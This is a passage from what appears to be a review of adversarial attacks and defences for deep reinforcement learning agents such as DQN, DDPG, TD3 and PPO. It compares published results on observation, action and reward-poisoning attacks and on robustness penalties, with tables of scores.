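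The attacker then changes each action to minimise $Q_{\text{adv}}$. An ordinary critic assumes that later actions will be unaltered, so an attacker who uses one makes the same mistake as Russo and Proutiere's short-sighted attacker. Nie and colleagues trained fresh critics of both kinds for each agent. They also tested uniform random noise and random changes of the maximum size. Their scores correspond to the following losses for standard TD3 and PPO:

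| Task | Agent | Score without attack | Uniform noise | Maximum random change | Ordinary critic | Planning critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | TD3 | 5,548 | 2% | 16% | 38% | 87% |
| Ant | PPO | 2,964 | 18% | 37% | 82% | 104% |
| Walker2d | TD3 | 3,953 | 1% | 9% | 51% | 81% |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,324 | 1% | 8% | 42% | 69% |
| Hopper | TD3 | 3,155 | 32% | 32% | 65% | 80% |
| Hopper | PPO | 3,180 | 8% | 15% | 51% | 54% |

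On Ant, TD3 lost almost none of its reward under uniform noise but 87% of it when the attacker planned ahead. It still lost a smaller share than PPO, whose score started much lower. On Hopper, where the two agents started with nearly equal scores, TD3 lost more than PPO under all four attacks. If both agents faced the same attack budget, the Hopper result is evidence against the idea that twin critics and target noise generally protect an agent from altered actions.

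Nie and colleagues also trained TD3 with random noise added to the actions that the environment executed. This is closer to adversarial training than TD3's own noise in the target, because the agent experiences the consequences of the disturbed actions. Under the planning attack, this training raised the score from 719 to 2,130 in Ant, 740 to 1,064 in Walker2d and 621 to 778 in Hopper, but left it about the same in HalfCheetah. The agents still lost 60% to 74% of their reward, so while random noise may give some protection, it doesn't prepare an agent for a sequence of changes designed to make it fail.

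### Observation attacks on TD3 and PPO

PPO, like TD3, is vulnerable to observation attacks. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* reports both agents' scores under four attacks, with the same attack budget for both agents within each task. In Hopper, TD3 scored between 267 and 1,629, and PPO between 217 and 700. In Walker2d, TD3 scored between 187 and 762, and PPO between −38 and 3,510.

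PPO's lowest score was below TD3's on both tasks, even though one attack in Walker2d left PPO with 3,510 and TD3 with 478. Testing with that attack alone would have suggested that PPO was far more robust. The TD3 agents were pre-trained models from earlier work, whereas the PPO agents were new, so the small differences between their lowest scores may not reflect the algorithms.

### DDPG in recent comparisons

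TD3 and SAC have largely replaced DDPG in recent robustness research. Nie and colleagues tested TD3 as their deterministic agent. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 robust learning methods under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance, but the standard agents in its online experiments are PPO, TRPO and SAC. Both the robust and the standard agents performed markedly worse as the disturbances grew. Methods did not reliably work best against the type of disturbance they were designed to resist.

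*A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) discusses controlling an underwater vehicle with the five algorithms that Liu and colleagues attacked. It notes that comparisons of these algorithm families using the same environment, reward and evaluation code are still uncommon. Results for TD3 are an unreliable substitute for tests of DDPG, because the two agents ranked at opposite ends under simple disturbances but both ranked at the bottom under white-box observation attacks.

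## Experiments that corrupt the agent's training

An attack during training can do lasting damage, because it changes the agent's weights. Researchers first tried this on DQN agents by altering their observations. In later experiments, researchers falsified the rewards of both DQN and DDPG agents.

### Teaching DQN to lose at Pong

In a policy induction attack, the attacker alters the agent's observations during training so that it learns a policy of the attacker's choice. Behzadan and Munir (2017) designed such an attack against DQN in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*. Their attacker can change the screen's pixels but not the score. It knows the reward function, the format of the agent's input and roughly how often the agent refreshes its target network, but not the network's architecture or weights.

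Before the agent starts training, the attacker trains a separate DQN whose reward is the negative of the game score, so that it learns to lose. The attacker also creates a replica of the agent's network with random starting weights. At each step of the agent's training, the attacker looks up the action that the losing DQN would take in the next state, then searches for a small change to the next image that gives this action the highest value in the replica. The agent receives the altered image, and the attacker trains the replica on the same transition to keep it similar to the agent's network.

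The altered image can make the agent immediately take the action the attacker chose. DQN also uses the image to compute its training target, which includes the largest Q-value in the next state. But the rewards remain accurate, so an agent that keeps losing points after seeing a certain kind of altered image could learn to respond to it differently. The attacker therefore has to compute new alterations as the agent's network changes.

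Behzadan and Munir first checked that a DQN can be misled at all stages of training on Pong. At regular intervals, they took 100 observations from the agent's memory and tried to make the network prefer a different, randomly chosen action. JSMA, which changes only the most influential inputs, succeeded every time. FGSM with a fixed budget became about 1% less successful with every 100,000 training observations.

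More than 70% of the alterations computed for one network also affected a second network. This was an easy test of transfer because the two networks had similar architectures and had learned from the same stored experience. But the test resembles the attack, in which the replica learns from the agent's own observations.

In the full attack, the agent's reward soon fell below that of an unattacked agent, and the agent kept losing for the rest of the experiment. The altered images may have damaged the agent's weights, or they may have misled it at each moment, as they would mislead a trained agent. Scores recorded during the attack don't show which happened, so an experimenter has to test the agent afterwards on unaltered images to find out.

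### When the attack is intermittent

In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017), Behzadan and Munir began attacking DQN agents in Breakout and Pong when the agents had nearly finished learning. The attacker had full access to the network and used FGSM with a budget of 0.004, about one brightness level out of 255. At each step, the attacker altered the observation with a fixed probability of 20%, 40%, 80% or 100%.

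At 20% and 40%, the agents' scores fell and then recovered while the attack continued. When these agents later played without interference, they did almost as well as agents that had never been attacked. At 80% and 100%, the agents didn't recover during the experiment. They also played badly on unaltered images, which shows that the heavier attacks had damaged their weights.

Behzadan and Munir suggest that an agent can recover only after its replay buffer contains enough altered observations for the random batches to represent them. This might explain why recovery took time, but not why it failed at 80% and 100%, where the buffer fills with altered observations fastest.

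A shortage of accurate records could explain that failure. If the attacker chooses which observations to alter independently, both states in a transition are accurate in 64% of records at an attack rate of 20%, 36% at 40%, 4% at 80%, and none at 100%. DDPG also learns from a replay buffer, so it would probably show a similar pattern, but the experiment included only DQN.

The agents that trained under attack were also more robust than ordinary agents when the attacker later altered every observation. How the agents explored also made a difference. Some used ε-greedy exploration, which sometimes picks random actions, and others used NoisyNet, which adds adjustable noise to the network's weights. In the attacks from which both kinds recovered, the ε-greedy agents' scores fell less, but the NoisyNet agents began to recover sooner. Both kinds choose the highest-valued action from the same list,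 so the decision rule alone doesn't determine how well an agent withstands an attack during training.

### False rewards for a trained DQN agent

Zhang, Ma and colleagues attacked a DQN agent that had learned to balance the pole in cart-pole for the full 200 steps. The agent kept training while one of two attackers changed its rewards. The first subtracted 1.1 from every reward, which is the constant shift described earlier. The second used TD3 to learn how to change the reward at each step, aiming to lower the score of the agent's current policy. TD3 is suitable because the change to a reward is a real number.

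The agent's performance fell much faster under the learned attack, probably because the constant change is the same for both of the agent's actions. It makes an action look worse only if that action prolongs the episode, and the agent has to learn this gradually through bootstrapping. The learned attacker can penalise the correct push, or reward the wrong one, in a particular state.

The experiment gave the learned attacker several advantages. The framework lets the attacker observe the agent's internal state, which for DQN includes the network's weights and the stored transitions. To shorten this input, the researchers froze every layer of the network except the last, so most of the network could no longer learn. The attackers also trained for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, and few real attackers could train for 5 million steps against copies of the agent they intended to poison.

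### Poisoning rewards without knowing the algorithm

Xu and colleagues designed attacks that need much less information. Their attacker knows the possible states and actions but not the learning algorithm, the network or the task's dynamics. The attacker sees each state, action and reward as it occurs but has no significant memory or computing power to learn from past ones. Because the method doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, they could use it against DDPG, TD3, SAC, PPO and variants of DQN.

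In an evasion attack, the attacker penalises the agent whenever its action matches that of a chosen policy. A good policy, which the attacker can train in advance, is usually the best choice because the agent then learns to avoid good actions. In an inducing attack, the attacker generates a random policy and penalises every action that differs from that policy's. Continuous actions almost never match exactly, so the attacker treats two actions as the same if they are within a set distance of each other.

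An agent can avoid the penalties in either attack by behaving as the attacker wants, so the attacker has to falsify fewer rewards as training goes on. In MountainCar, with a penalty of 10 and no limit on how many rewards the attacker could falsify, the number falsified per training epoch fell towards zero.

In the main experiments, the attacker falsified between 0.5% and 20% of rewards. Xu and colleagues also limited the size of each change and the total change per episode, and scaled both limits to the task. In MountainCar, they put the worst score at −200 and the best at −100, with at most 200 steps per episode, so the average reward per step can vary by 0.5. The attacker could change one reward by up to 2.5, five times that range, and all the rewards in an episode by up to 200 in total. That total allows 80 changes of the full size, which would cover 40% of the steps in a full-length episode.

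| Task | Agents | Training steps | Largest change to a reward, as a multiple of the range of average rewards | Share of a full-length episode the attacker can change by the full amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | DQN variants | 80,000 | 5.0 | 20% |
| LunarLander | DQN variants | 120,000 | 3.3 | 20% |
| MountainCar | DQN variants | 80,000 | 5.0 | 40% |
| Acrobot | DQN variants | 80,000 | 5.0 | 25% |
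| HalfCheetah | Continuous-action agents | 600,000 | 3.5 | 15% |
| Hopper | Continuous-action agents | 600,000 | 6.3 | 10% |
| Walker2d | Continuous-action agents | 600,000 | 5.0 | 10% |
| Swimmer | Continuous-action agents | 600,000 | 6.7 | 10% |

The limits on single rewards were similar for the two families, but the limits per episode were looser against the DQN variants. DQN and DDPG also never trained on the same task. These differences alone would prevent ranking the two families, even if one had clearly lost more.

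### Results for DQN variants and PPO

The two value-based agents were dueling DQN and double dueling DQN. Dueling DQN's network separately estimates the value of the state and the relative merit of each action, then combines the two. Double dueling DQN also uses the training target from Double DQN.

Xu and colleagues scored each agent by its best policy at any point in training. This makes the test hard for the attacker, because the agent needs only one good epoch to score well. Even so, an evasion attack that falsified 4% of rewards in MountainCar kept dueling DQN at −200, the lowest possible score. In Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a jointed pendulum, falsifying 2% of rewards kept double dueling DQN at −500, also the minimum.

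MountainCar may exaggerate DQN's weakness. Every episode in which the agent fails to reach the flag scores −200, so the agent has nothing to learn from until it succeeds by chance. An attacker who prevents early successes can stop the agent from learning at all. DDPG might be just as vulnerable in a task with this kind of reward.

Xu and colleagues also list four cases in which an attack failed. An evasion attack based on a random policy failed against double dueling DQN in LunarLander. The inducing attack failed against the same algorithm in Acrobot and against PPO in Swimmer. A variant that adds bonuses for following a random policy, instead of penalties for departing from it, failed against double dueling DQN in CartPole.

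Although three of the four failures involve a DQN variant, they don't show that DQN resists poisoning better than DDPG. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent ended up with a lower score than it did both without an attack and under a simple random attack, so even a small loss counts as a success. The attack on CartPole failed even with larger bonuses, probably because of the task, since an agent that balances the pole for longer also has more steps on which to collect the attacker's bonuses.

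The two DQN variants also responded differently to the same attacks. In MountainCar and Acrobot, penalties for departing from a random policy worked better against dueling DQN, while bonuses for following it worked better against double dueling DQN. Xu and colleagues suggest that double dueling DQN spends more time on actions that look inferior, so it would incur more penalties and use up the attacker's budget sooner.

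PPO, which has no replay buffer, was also vulnerable. Without an attack, a PPO agent in a separate test on Swimmer averaged 30.1 points per episode over its whole training run. An earlier attack called VA2C-P, which requires the attacker to know the learning algorithm, reduced the average to 25.5. Three versions of the evasion attack reduced it to 14.8, 7.1 and −2.2. VA2C-P works only against on-policy methods, so it can't be used to compare PPO with DQN or DDPG.

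### Random and reversed rewards

A faulty sensor or a careless human rater can produce false rewards without any plan to mislead the agent. Xu and colleagues' baseline attack, which adds a fixed amount to the reward at random steps, resembles this kind of error. They compared it with a deliberate attack that reverses the sign of each reward until it reaches its limit, which was 1% of rewards for both attacks.

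| Task | Agent | No attack | Fixed amount at random steps | Reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | DDPG | 9,341 | 6,622 | 7,463 |
| HalfCheetah | TD3 | 9,610 | 7,694 | 7,603 |
| Hopper | TD3 | 3,502 | 3,482 | 3,157 |
| Hopper | SAC | 3,496 | 3,355 | 3,521 |

DDPG and TD3 had similar scores in HalfCheetah without an attack, so their percentage losses are easy to compare. TD3 lost less than DDPG under the random attack (20% versus 29%) but about the same under reversed rewards (21% versus 20%), so these results don't show a consistent advantage for TD3.

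Random false rewards probably reduce performance in HalfCheetah by adding noise, since a uniform shift in reward should not change the best policy there. If the attacker changes 1% of rewards by 42, the largest amount permitted, the average reward shifts by only 0.42, but the standard deviation of the change is 4.2. A good DDPG agent earns about 9 points per step in this task, so noise of that size makes it much harder for the critic to learn accurate Q-values. Noise can also worsen DDPG's overestimation of Q-values, which TD3's second critic counters. This would fit TD3's smaller drop in performance.

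The reversal attack was deliberate but badly timed. It altered every reward from the start, so it used up its budget of 1% of the 600,000 training steps in the first 6,000, or six episodes of HalfCheetah. By then the robot has hardly learned to move, and reversing a reward close to zero changes very little. Such a brief attack seems unlikely to have lowered both agents' final scores by a fifth on its own. Some of the loss may be chance variation between training runs, which could also account for the difference between DDPG and TD3 under random changes.

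### Steering agents towards a chosen policy

The attacks so far, apart from policy induction, aim only to make the agent perform badly. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead try to make the agent imitate a particular policy $\pi^{\dagger}$. The attacker again doesn't know the algorithm or the task's dynamics. The false reward is

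$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \Delta\, d\big(a,\pi^{\dagger}(s)\big),$$

where $d$ measures how far the agent's action is from the target action. When the agent chooses from a list, $d$ is 0 for the target action and 1 for any other. When actions are continuous, $d$ is the Euclidean distance between the two actions divided by the largest distance possible. The attacker only has to subtract a penalty, and doesn't need to know the true reward.

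In their main experiments, Xu and Singh attacked double dueling DQN in MountainCar and TD3 in HalfCheetah. They tried to push each agent toward a target policy, which was random, medium-quality or expert. With a large enough penalty, both agents learned to choose actions close to the target policy's. A very small penalty sometimes had almost no effect, which is consistent with the threshold below which a false reward cannot change the policy that Q-learning learns.

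Xu and Singh also limited the total size of the false rewards. In one test on MountainCar, the attacker could change each reward by up to 3, but the changes could average no more than 0.3 per step over the whole training run. An attacker who changed every reward by 3 would reach the total limit after 10% of training. This happened to a simpler attack that also gave bonuses for the target action, and the agent soon began to return to its normal behaviour.

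The main attack lasted much longer because the attacker used none of its budget while the agent followed the target policy. Once the budget ran out, the agent drifted from that policy only slowly. By then it seldom tried other actions, so it received few true rewards that could correct its estimates. This agrees with the earlier analysis of false penalties.

### Results by algorithm under the targeted attack

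Xu and Singh attacked four more combinations of task and algorithm with an unlimited total budget. The table gives the average of $d$ over the whole training run, first without an attack and then with it. A lower average means the agent followed the target more closely.

| Task | Agent | Penalty $\Delta$ | Random target | Medium target | Expert target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | Double dueling DQN | 5 | 0.68 → 0.02 | 0.36 → 0.08 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
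| CartPole | Dueling DQN | 5 | 0.53 → 0.11 | 0.41 → 0.23 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Hopper | DDPG | 20 | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.54 → 0.17 | 0.52 → 0.21 |
| Walker2d | SAC | 30 | 0.31 → 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.30 |

The attack worked against every agent. For the expert target, it reduced the distance by 73% for double dueling DQN, 60% for DDPG, 45% for dueling DQN and 44% for SAC. DDPG falls between the two DQN variants, so even a naive comparison doesn't rank one family above the other.

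The four penalties are easier to compare than they appear, because each is between 5 and 6.3 times the range of average rewards that Xu and colleagues used in 2022. The distance measure is a bigger obstacle to comparison, because the same number describes different behaviour in the two families. A distance of 0.21 would mean that a value-based agent took an action other than the target at 21% of steps. For DDPG in Hopper, it could mean that each of the three motor commands was off by 21% of its range at every step.

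Chance levels also differ. An agent that picks actions at random will differ from the target two-thirds of the time with Acrobot's three actions and half the time with CartPole's two. For Hopper's three motors, two random settings are about 0.38 apart on average. Without an attack, the DQN variants' distances from the random target were very close to chance, at 0.68 on Acrobot and 0.53 on CartPole.

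A small distance also doesn't show how much harm the attack did. In CartPole, an agent that follows the expert target policy balances the pole perfectly and earns the maximum score of 500. Without an attack, dueling DQN chose a different action from this expert at 44% of steps, averaged over training. Many sequences of small pushes keep the pole upright, so a good agent may often choose different actions from the expert.

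The random target was the easiest to teach in all four tasks, perhaps because a randomly generated network often gives nearly the same action in most states, and an agent can learn such a policy without telling many states apart. If that is the reason, part of the difference between the rows comes from how complicated the target policies were.

Finally, the attack works better on agents that learn quickly. A slow learner spends more of its training far from the target, so its average distance is larger and it looks more resistant. Average distance can measure resistance to poisoning only if the two families learn the unaltered task at similar speeds.

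A DQN agent could train on a version of Hopper with three settings for each motor, which gives it 27 actions. An experimenter could then use the same Euclidean distance and the same penalty for DQN and DDPG. The experimenter would also need to compare the true rewards of the learned policies, which matter more to the agent's owner than how closely the policies match the target.

### Why continuous agents need a sloping penalty

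The TD3 experiments support one part of the mathematical analysis, that an attacker can steer an actor only by creating a slope in the critic's estimate.

In HalfCheetah, Xu and Singh compared their sloping penalty with a fixed one that applies whenever the agent's action is more than a certain distance from the target. With the same maximum penalty, the fixed penalty required more total corruption and left TD3's actions further from the target. It still worked poorly when both attacks had the same total budget.

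The critic's slope could explain this. If the actor's output is far outside the permitted distance, small changes to it don't change a fixed penalty, so the critic can't learn from the penalty which direction would increase the reward. With the sloping penalty, any movement towards the target increases the reward. At $\Delta = 50$ with HalfCheetah's six motors, the false reward rises by about 10 for each unit the action moves towards the target.

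Xu and Singh give a related explanation based on exploration. If the permitted distance is small, the agent may never find an action that avoids the penalty, and if it is large, the agent can settle on an action that isn't very close to the target. DDPG trains its actor the same way as TD3, so an attacker of DDPG should face the same difficulty. An attacker of a DQN agent can use a fixed penalty because the agent explores at random and tries each action on its list from time to time.

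### Noisy observations and distributional agents

During training, observations can be wrong even without an attacker, for example because a sensor is inaccurate. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations*, studied both random noise and deliberate alterations. Unlike most research on observation attacks, their work assumes the agent never had clean observations to learn from.

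They first considered a table of values for a fixed policy. If a state $s$ appears to the agent as $v$ with probability $N(v|s)$, the agent behaves as if it followed the policy

$$\pi'(a|s) = \sum_v N(v|s)\,\pi(a|v).$$

Suppose the mountain car's sensor reports the wrong direction of motion 20% of the time, and the policy always pushes in the reported direction. The car then pushes the wrong way 20% of the time. The value estimates converge to the values of this mixture of right and wrong pushes, which may be much lower than those of the original policy. Deliberate alterations are the special case in which each state always appears as the permitted observation that does the most harm.

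Convergence becomes less certain when the agent estimates values from features of the state instead of storing them in a table. For a linear estimate, Sun and colleagues' proof needs an extra condition on the noise. Neither the original guarantee nor the extended one holds for DQN and DDPG, which use nonlinear networks.

Their proposed remedy is a distributional agent, which estimates how likely each possible return of an action is, whereas DQN estimates only the average. An average of −40 in MountainCar could mean that the car always needs 40 more steps, or that it needs 20 or 60 with equal probability. DQN would learn −40 in both cases, but a distributional agent would learn a different distribution for each.

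Sun and colleagues argue that this makes training more stable because it limits the gradient of the loss. Let $x$ be the features that the network computes from an observation, $w$ the weights that turn them into a value estimate, and $U$ the training target. For half the squared error, the gradient with respect to the features has length

$$\left\|\nabla_x\, \tfrac{1}{2}(U - w^{\top}x)^2\right\| = |U - w^{\top}x|\;\|w\|.$$

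It grows with the error, without any upper limit. A categorical distributional agent divides the possible returns into ranges and uses a softmax to give each range a probability $f_i$. If the target probabilities are $q_i$ and each range has its own weights $w_i$, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\sum_i (f_i - q_i)\,w_i.$$

The absolute differences between two sets of probabilities add up to at most 2, so if no $w_i$ is longer than $l$, the gradient can't be longer than $2l$, however wrong the prediction is. If $l = 1$ and a corrupted observation raises the error in the average return from 2 to 50, the squared-error gradient can grow from 2 to 50, while the categorical gradient stays at 2 or below.

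The difference may be smaller in practice. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, which also depends on the size of the features, and noise can increase that size for either kind of agent. A budget on the noise also limits the squared-error gradient. The 2015 version of DQN clips the error term in its update to between −1 and 1, which has a similar effect to the categorical loss.

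The experiments compare DQN with QR-DQN, its distributional counterpart, and DDPG with D4PG, a version with a distributional critic. Sun and colleagues conclude that distributional agents are generally less vulnerable to random and deliberate noise in classic control tasks, continuous control and Atari games. The gradient argument doesn't directly explain the QR-DQN results, however, because QR-DQN estimates quantiles of the return instead of the probabilities of fixed ranges.

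With these pairings, an experiment can change how an agent learns values without changing how it chooses actions. QR-DQN still picks the action with the highest average return from a list, and D4PG still uses an actor's output. If a distributional critic protects both families, part of their weakness during training must come from the value estimates that both rely on.

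## What changes when a suspected weakness is removed

Sun and colleagues changed how agents of both kinds learn values but left their decision rules alone. Other researchers have changed the shape of the value function, added memory or penalised oversensitive networks, and then attacked the agents again. If the changed feature helped make the original agent vulnerable, the new agent should lose less reward under attack. This reasoning works best when everything else stays the same, which is rarely the case because most of these changes also affect how well the agent performs without an attack.

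### Smooth value functions

Pattanaik and colleagues suggest that the shape of the value function explains why Q-learning with radial basis functions resisted their attacks better than Double DQN. Radial basis functions vary smoothly, whereas the Double DQN network's Q-values consist of straight pieces that meet at sharp edges, because its units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged.

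The size of the perturbation needed to change a value-based agent's action depends on how steep the Q-values are, so sharp edges alone don't make an agent vulnerable. For example, $0.1|x|$ has a corner but is never steeper than 0.1, while the smooth function $\sin(100x)$ reaches a slope of 100. The explanation therefore works only if the radial basis functions also made the Q-values flatter.

The settings for cart-pole make this plausible. Each bump has a variance of 2/9, or a standard deviation of 0.47, and the state components range from 0 to 1. Moving one component by 0.05 changes a bump of height 1 by at most 0.064. But the Q-value is a weighted sum of bumps, so large weights could still make it steep. Pattanaik and colleagues don't report the slopes for either agent.

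The agents differed in other ways. In MountainCar, the Double DQN network had two layers of 100 units and trained for 40,000 steps. The other agent divided each of the two state components into four bins and trained for 60,000 steps at ten times the learning rate. Q-learning with radial basis functions typically uses neither a replay buffer nor a target network. The published curves also divide each agent's reward by its own score without an attack, so they don't show whether the two agents performed equally well before the attack. A cleaner test would keep the Double DQN network and its training and replace only the units that create the sharp edges.

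### Memory

Russo and Proutiere expected DRQN, which has memory, to resist attacks because an attacked agent no longer sees the true state, and memory helps when an agent sees only part of what it needs. Suppose the mountain car's last few reported positions moved steadily to the right, and the sensor now reports that the car is rolling left. Only an agent that remembers the earlier positions has evidence that the new report is wrong.

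The losses in discrete MountainCar, 16.8% for DRQN and 28.5% for DQN, are not directly comparable because the attacker had trained against the only DRQN agent but just one of the three DQN agents. That DQN agent lost 49.9%, so among agents the attacker had trained against, memory cut the loss by two-thirds. In cart-pole, memory cut the loss only from 16.5% to 13.8%.

The large difference in MountainCar may again reflect one unusually weak DQN agent. Russo and Proutiere's attacker may also have been less suited to DRQN, because it chooses each false observation based on the current state. That is enough against DQN, whose action depends only on the observation it receives, but DRQN's action also depends on its memory, which the attacker doesn't observe. An attacker with its own memory might do more damage to DRQN.

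An actor can have a memory layer too, so even a confirmed benefit would not separate DQN from DDPG.

### A penalty for each decision rule

Zhang and colleagues came closer to a controlled test. They added one term to the training loss of DQN and DDPG agents and kept the networks, learning rates and number of training steps the same. The only exception they list is the game RoadRunner, where they also updated the target network less often. They call the new agents SA-DQN and SA-DDPG, where SA stands for "state-adversarial".

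The DQN term penalises the agent when a permitted alteration could make another action overtake the best one. If $a^*$ is the best action for the true observation $s$, and $B(s)$ is the set of observations the attacker may present, the penalty is

$$\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s \in B(s)}\;\max_{a \ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a) - Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\; -c\Big\},$$

where $c$ is a small positive number. Suppose pushing right is best for the mountain car, but some permitted observation would make coasting look better by 0.4. The penalty for that state is 0.4, and training pushes it down. Once pushing right leads by at least $c$ for every permitted observation, the term stays at $-c$ and has no further effect.

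The DDPG term penalises the largest change in action that the attacker can cause:

$$\sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \|\mu(s) - \mu(\hat s)\|_2.$$

This penalty falls to zero only if the actor gives the same action for every permitted observation, so it pushes the actor towards a flatter response even where the task needs the action to vary. In the one-step task with reward $1-(a-s)^2$, the actor $a=s$ is already optimal. With a penalty weight of 1 and ε = 0.05, the actor of the form $a=ks$ that scores best once the penalty is included has $k = 0.925$. It loses 0.0019 in reward without an attack and 0.0075 under one, compared with 0 and 0.0025 for $a=s$. The penalty helps an actor that is steeper than the task requires, like the earlier $a=10s$, but can harm one that isn't.

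Computing either penalty requires finding the worst permitted observation, which is hard to do exactly. Zhang and colleagues tried two approximations. One searches for that observation with gradient steps, plus random noise for DDPG, as in MAD, but it can miss the worst case. The other uses convex relaxation to compute an upper limit on the penalty and minimises that limit, which tends to be higher than the true penalty.

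The agents first trained without the penalty, for 1.5 million of 6 million steps in the Atari games and 1 million of 2 million steps in the physics tasks. The budget used in the penalty then rose gradually to its full size. The agents acted on accurate observations throughout training.

### DQN after the penalty

The Atari tests used Double DQN agents and a ten-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by at most one brightness level (1/255). Each cell gives the average score without the attack, then with it.

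| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.0 → −21.0 | 34.0 → 0.0 | 1,308 → 56 |
| Attack on half the frames | 10.1 → −21.0 | 25.4 → 0.0 | 1,126 → 9 |
| Penalty, by search | 21.0 → 21.0 | 33.9 → 23.7 | 1,245 → 1,006 |
| Penalty, by relaxation | 21.0 → 21.0 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 1,235 → 1,232 |

The agents trained with the relaxation penalty lost almost no reward under attack, although they still took the highest-valued action from the same list. Choosing actions this way therefore doesn't make collapse unavoidable. The standard agents collapsed because small changes to the pixels changed their Q-values too much relative to the gaps between them.

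For Pong and Freeway, Zhang and colleagues could also certify that no alteration within the budget would change any of the agent's actions in the test episodes. They could certify 98.4% of actions in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. The RoadRunner agent still scored about 44,700 under attack, roughly the same as without one, and a 50-step attack was no more effective. A different attack might lower the score, since more than half of the agent's actions were uncertified. The Pong agent trained with the search penalty kept its perfect score under PGD even though none of its actions were certified.

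Full protection is possible partly because an attacker who can change each pixel by only one brightness level can't make one real Atari frame look like another. When the ball in Pong moves by one pixel, some pixels change by far more than that. A perfect agent could therefore always tell the frames apart, and the attack succeeds only because the trained network responds to differences that have no meaning in the game. In a task with continuous states, a slightly altered observation usually matches another real state that may require a different action. If the agent has to switch actions somewhere, states just beside the switching point remain vulnerable however it trains.

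With the penalty, the certified Freeway agent scored 12% less than the standard agent when neither was attacked, and training took about 50 hours instead of 15 on a single graphics processor. The guarantee covers only changes of up to one brightness level. Korkmaz's 2023 finding that hardened Atari agents remained vulnerable is compatible with these certificates if the changes in that study were larger.

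Simply attacking the agent during training did not work. Behzadan and Munir reported in 2017 that such training raised a DQN agent's Pong score under FGSM attack from −21 to −5. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent the same way, but it scored −21 against ten steps of PGD with nearly the same budget, and it had also become a much worse player. One likely reason is that such an agent has to learn the game from episodes in which the attack keeps forcing it to make mistakes, whereas the penalty does not force mistakes.

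### DDPG after the penalty

For DDPG, Zhang and colleagues trained 11 agents per method and task, then reported the one with the median score under attack. The second number in each cell is the lowest average score under any of five attacks. The budgets are multiples of each state component's standard deviation.

| Task | Budget | Standard DDPG | Attack on half the steps | Penalty, by search | Penalty, by relaxation |
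|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.2 | 1,487 → 142 | 1,522 → 31 | 2,186 → 2,007 | 2,254 → 1,820 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,302 → 606 | 2,694 → 41 | 3,068 → 1,609 | 3,128 → 1,202 |
| InvertedPendulum | 0.3 | 1,000 → 92 | 1,000 → 39 | 1,000 → 423 | 1,000 → 1,000 |
| Reacher | 1.5 | −4.4 → −27.9 | −5.2 → −25.8 | −5.4 → −12.1 | −5.2 → −12.4 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 1,870 → 790 | 1,818 → 837 | 3,318 → 1,210 | 4,540 → 1,986 |

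The penalty raised the score under attack in all five tasks, and the improvement held across the 11 training runs. The agents still used an actor, a critic and a replay buffer. An oversensitive actor was therefore a cause of DDPG's lower scores under attack, as oversensitive Q-values were for DQN.

The result in Walker2d is less clear. The standard agent kept 42% of its score under attack, and the agent with the relaxation penalty kept 44%. The penalty more than doubled the score both with and without the attack, so it seems to have improved the agent's walking rather than its resistance to attack. Scores also varied widely between episodes. In Ant, by contrast, the share kept rose from 10% to 81%.

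Retraining on attacked observations made agents perform worse in three of the five tasks. Pattanaik and colleagues had proposed this method for DDPG and shown that it helped when they changed physical properties such as the robot's mass. That benefit evidently didn't carry over to false sensor readings. When Zhang and colleagues tested the method against observation attacks, the retrained Hopper agent scored 1,789 under the critic attack, the kind it had trained on, while the standard agent scored 2,504.

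The penalty also worked on PPO, whose actor samples its actions. In Humanoid, a simulated walking task with 376 inputs, the standard PPO agent's score fell from 5,271 to 884 under attack, while the score of the agent with the search penalty fell from 6,624 to 6,074. Penalising sensitivity therefore helped DQN, DDPG and PPO, even though they choose actions in different ways.

DQN recovered almost completely and DDPG only partly, but the attacks differed too much in size to show which family is easier to protect. The DQN agents faced a change of one brightness level in images. The attacker against DDPG in Reacher could move every reading by one and a half standard deviations, enough to make the readings match a quite different position of the arm.

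### What a bound on the action leaves open

The penalty also lowered the upper bound, computed by convex relaxation, on how far a DDPG agent's action can move. The table shows this bound as a Euclidean distance averaged over test episodes. Each motor command ranges from −1 to 1.

| Task | Limit, standard DDPG | Limit with relaxation penalty | Score lost by the penalised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3.972 | 0.181 | 19% |
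| Hopper | 2.612 | 0.050 | 62% |
| InvertedPendulum | 0.992 | 0.787 | 0% |
| Reacher | 1.491 | 0.202 | 7.2 points |
| Walker2d | 2.484 | 0.169 | 56% |

On Ant, the limit fell by a factor of 22, but real attacks may not have moved the action 22 times less. Training to keep the relaxed limit small also makes a network easier to analyse, so part of the fall may come from a less exaggerated limit. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues calculated the limit more tightly for the standard agents, which favours those agents in this comparison.

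A small limit on the action doesn't guarantee a small loss of reward. Of the five tasks, Hopper had the smallest limit and the largest percentage loss, while InvertedPendulum had the largest limit and the attacks didn't reduce its reward.

The individual attacks on Hopper help explain this. MAD, which is designed to move the action as far as possible, lowered the penalised agent's score only from 3,128 to 2,959. Robust Sarsa, which steers the agent towards low-value actions, lowered it to 1,258. Both attacks were limited to the same narrow range of actions, so the direction of the change must have mattered more than its size. Small errors in the same direction can also build up. A constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared in a vehicle's acceleration puts it 2.5 metres off course after ten seconds. Hopper's episode ends when the robot falls, so a slight loss of balance can eliminate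 all later reward.

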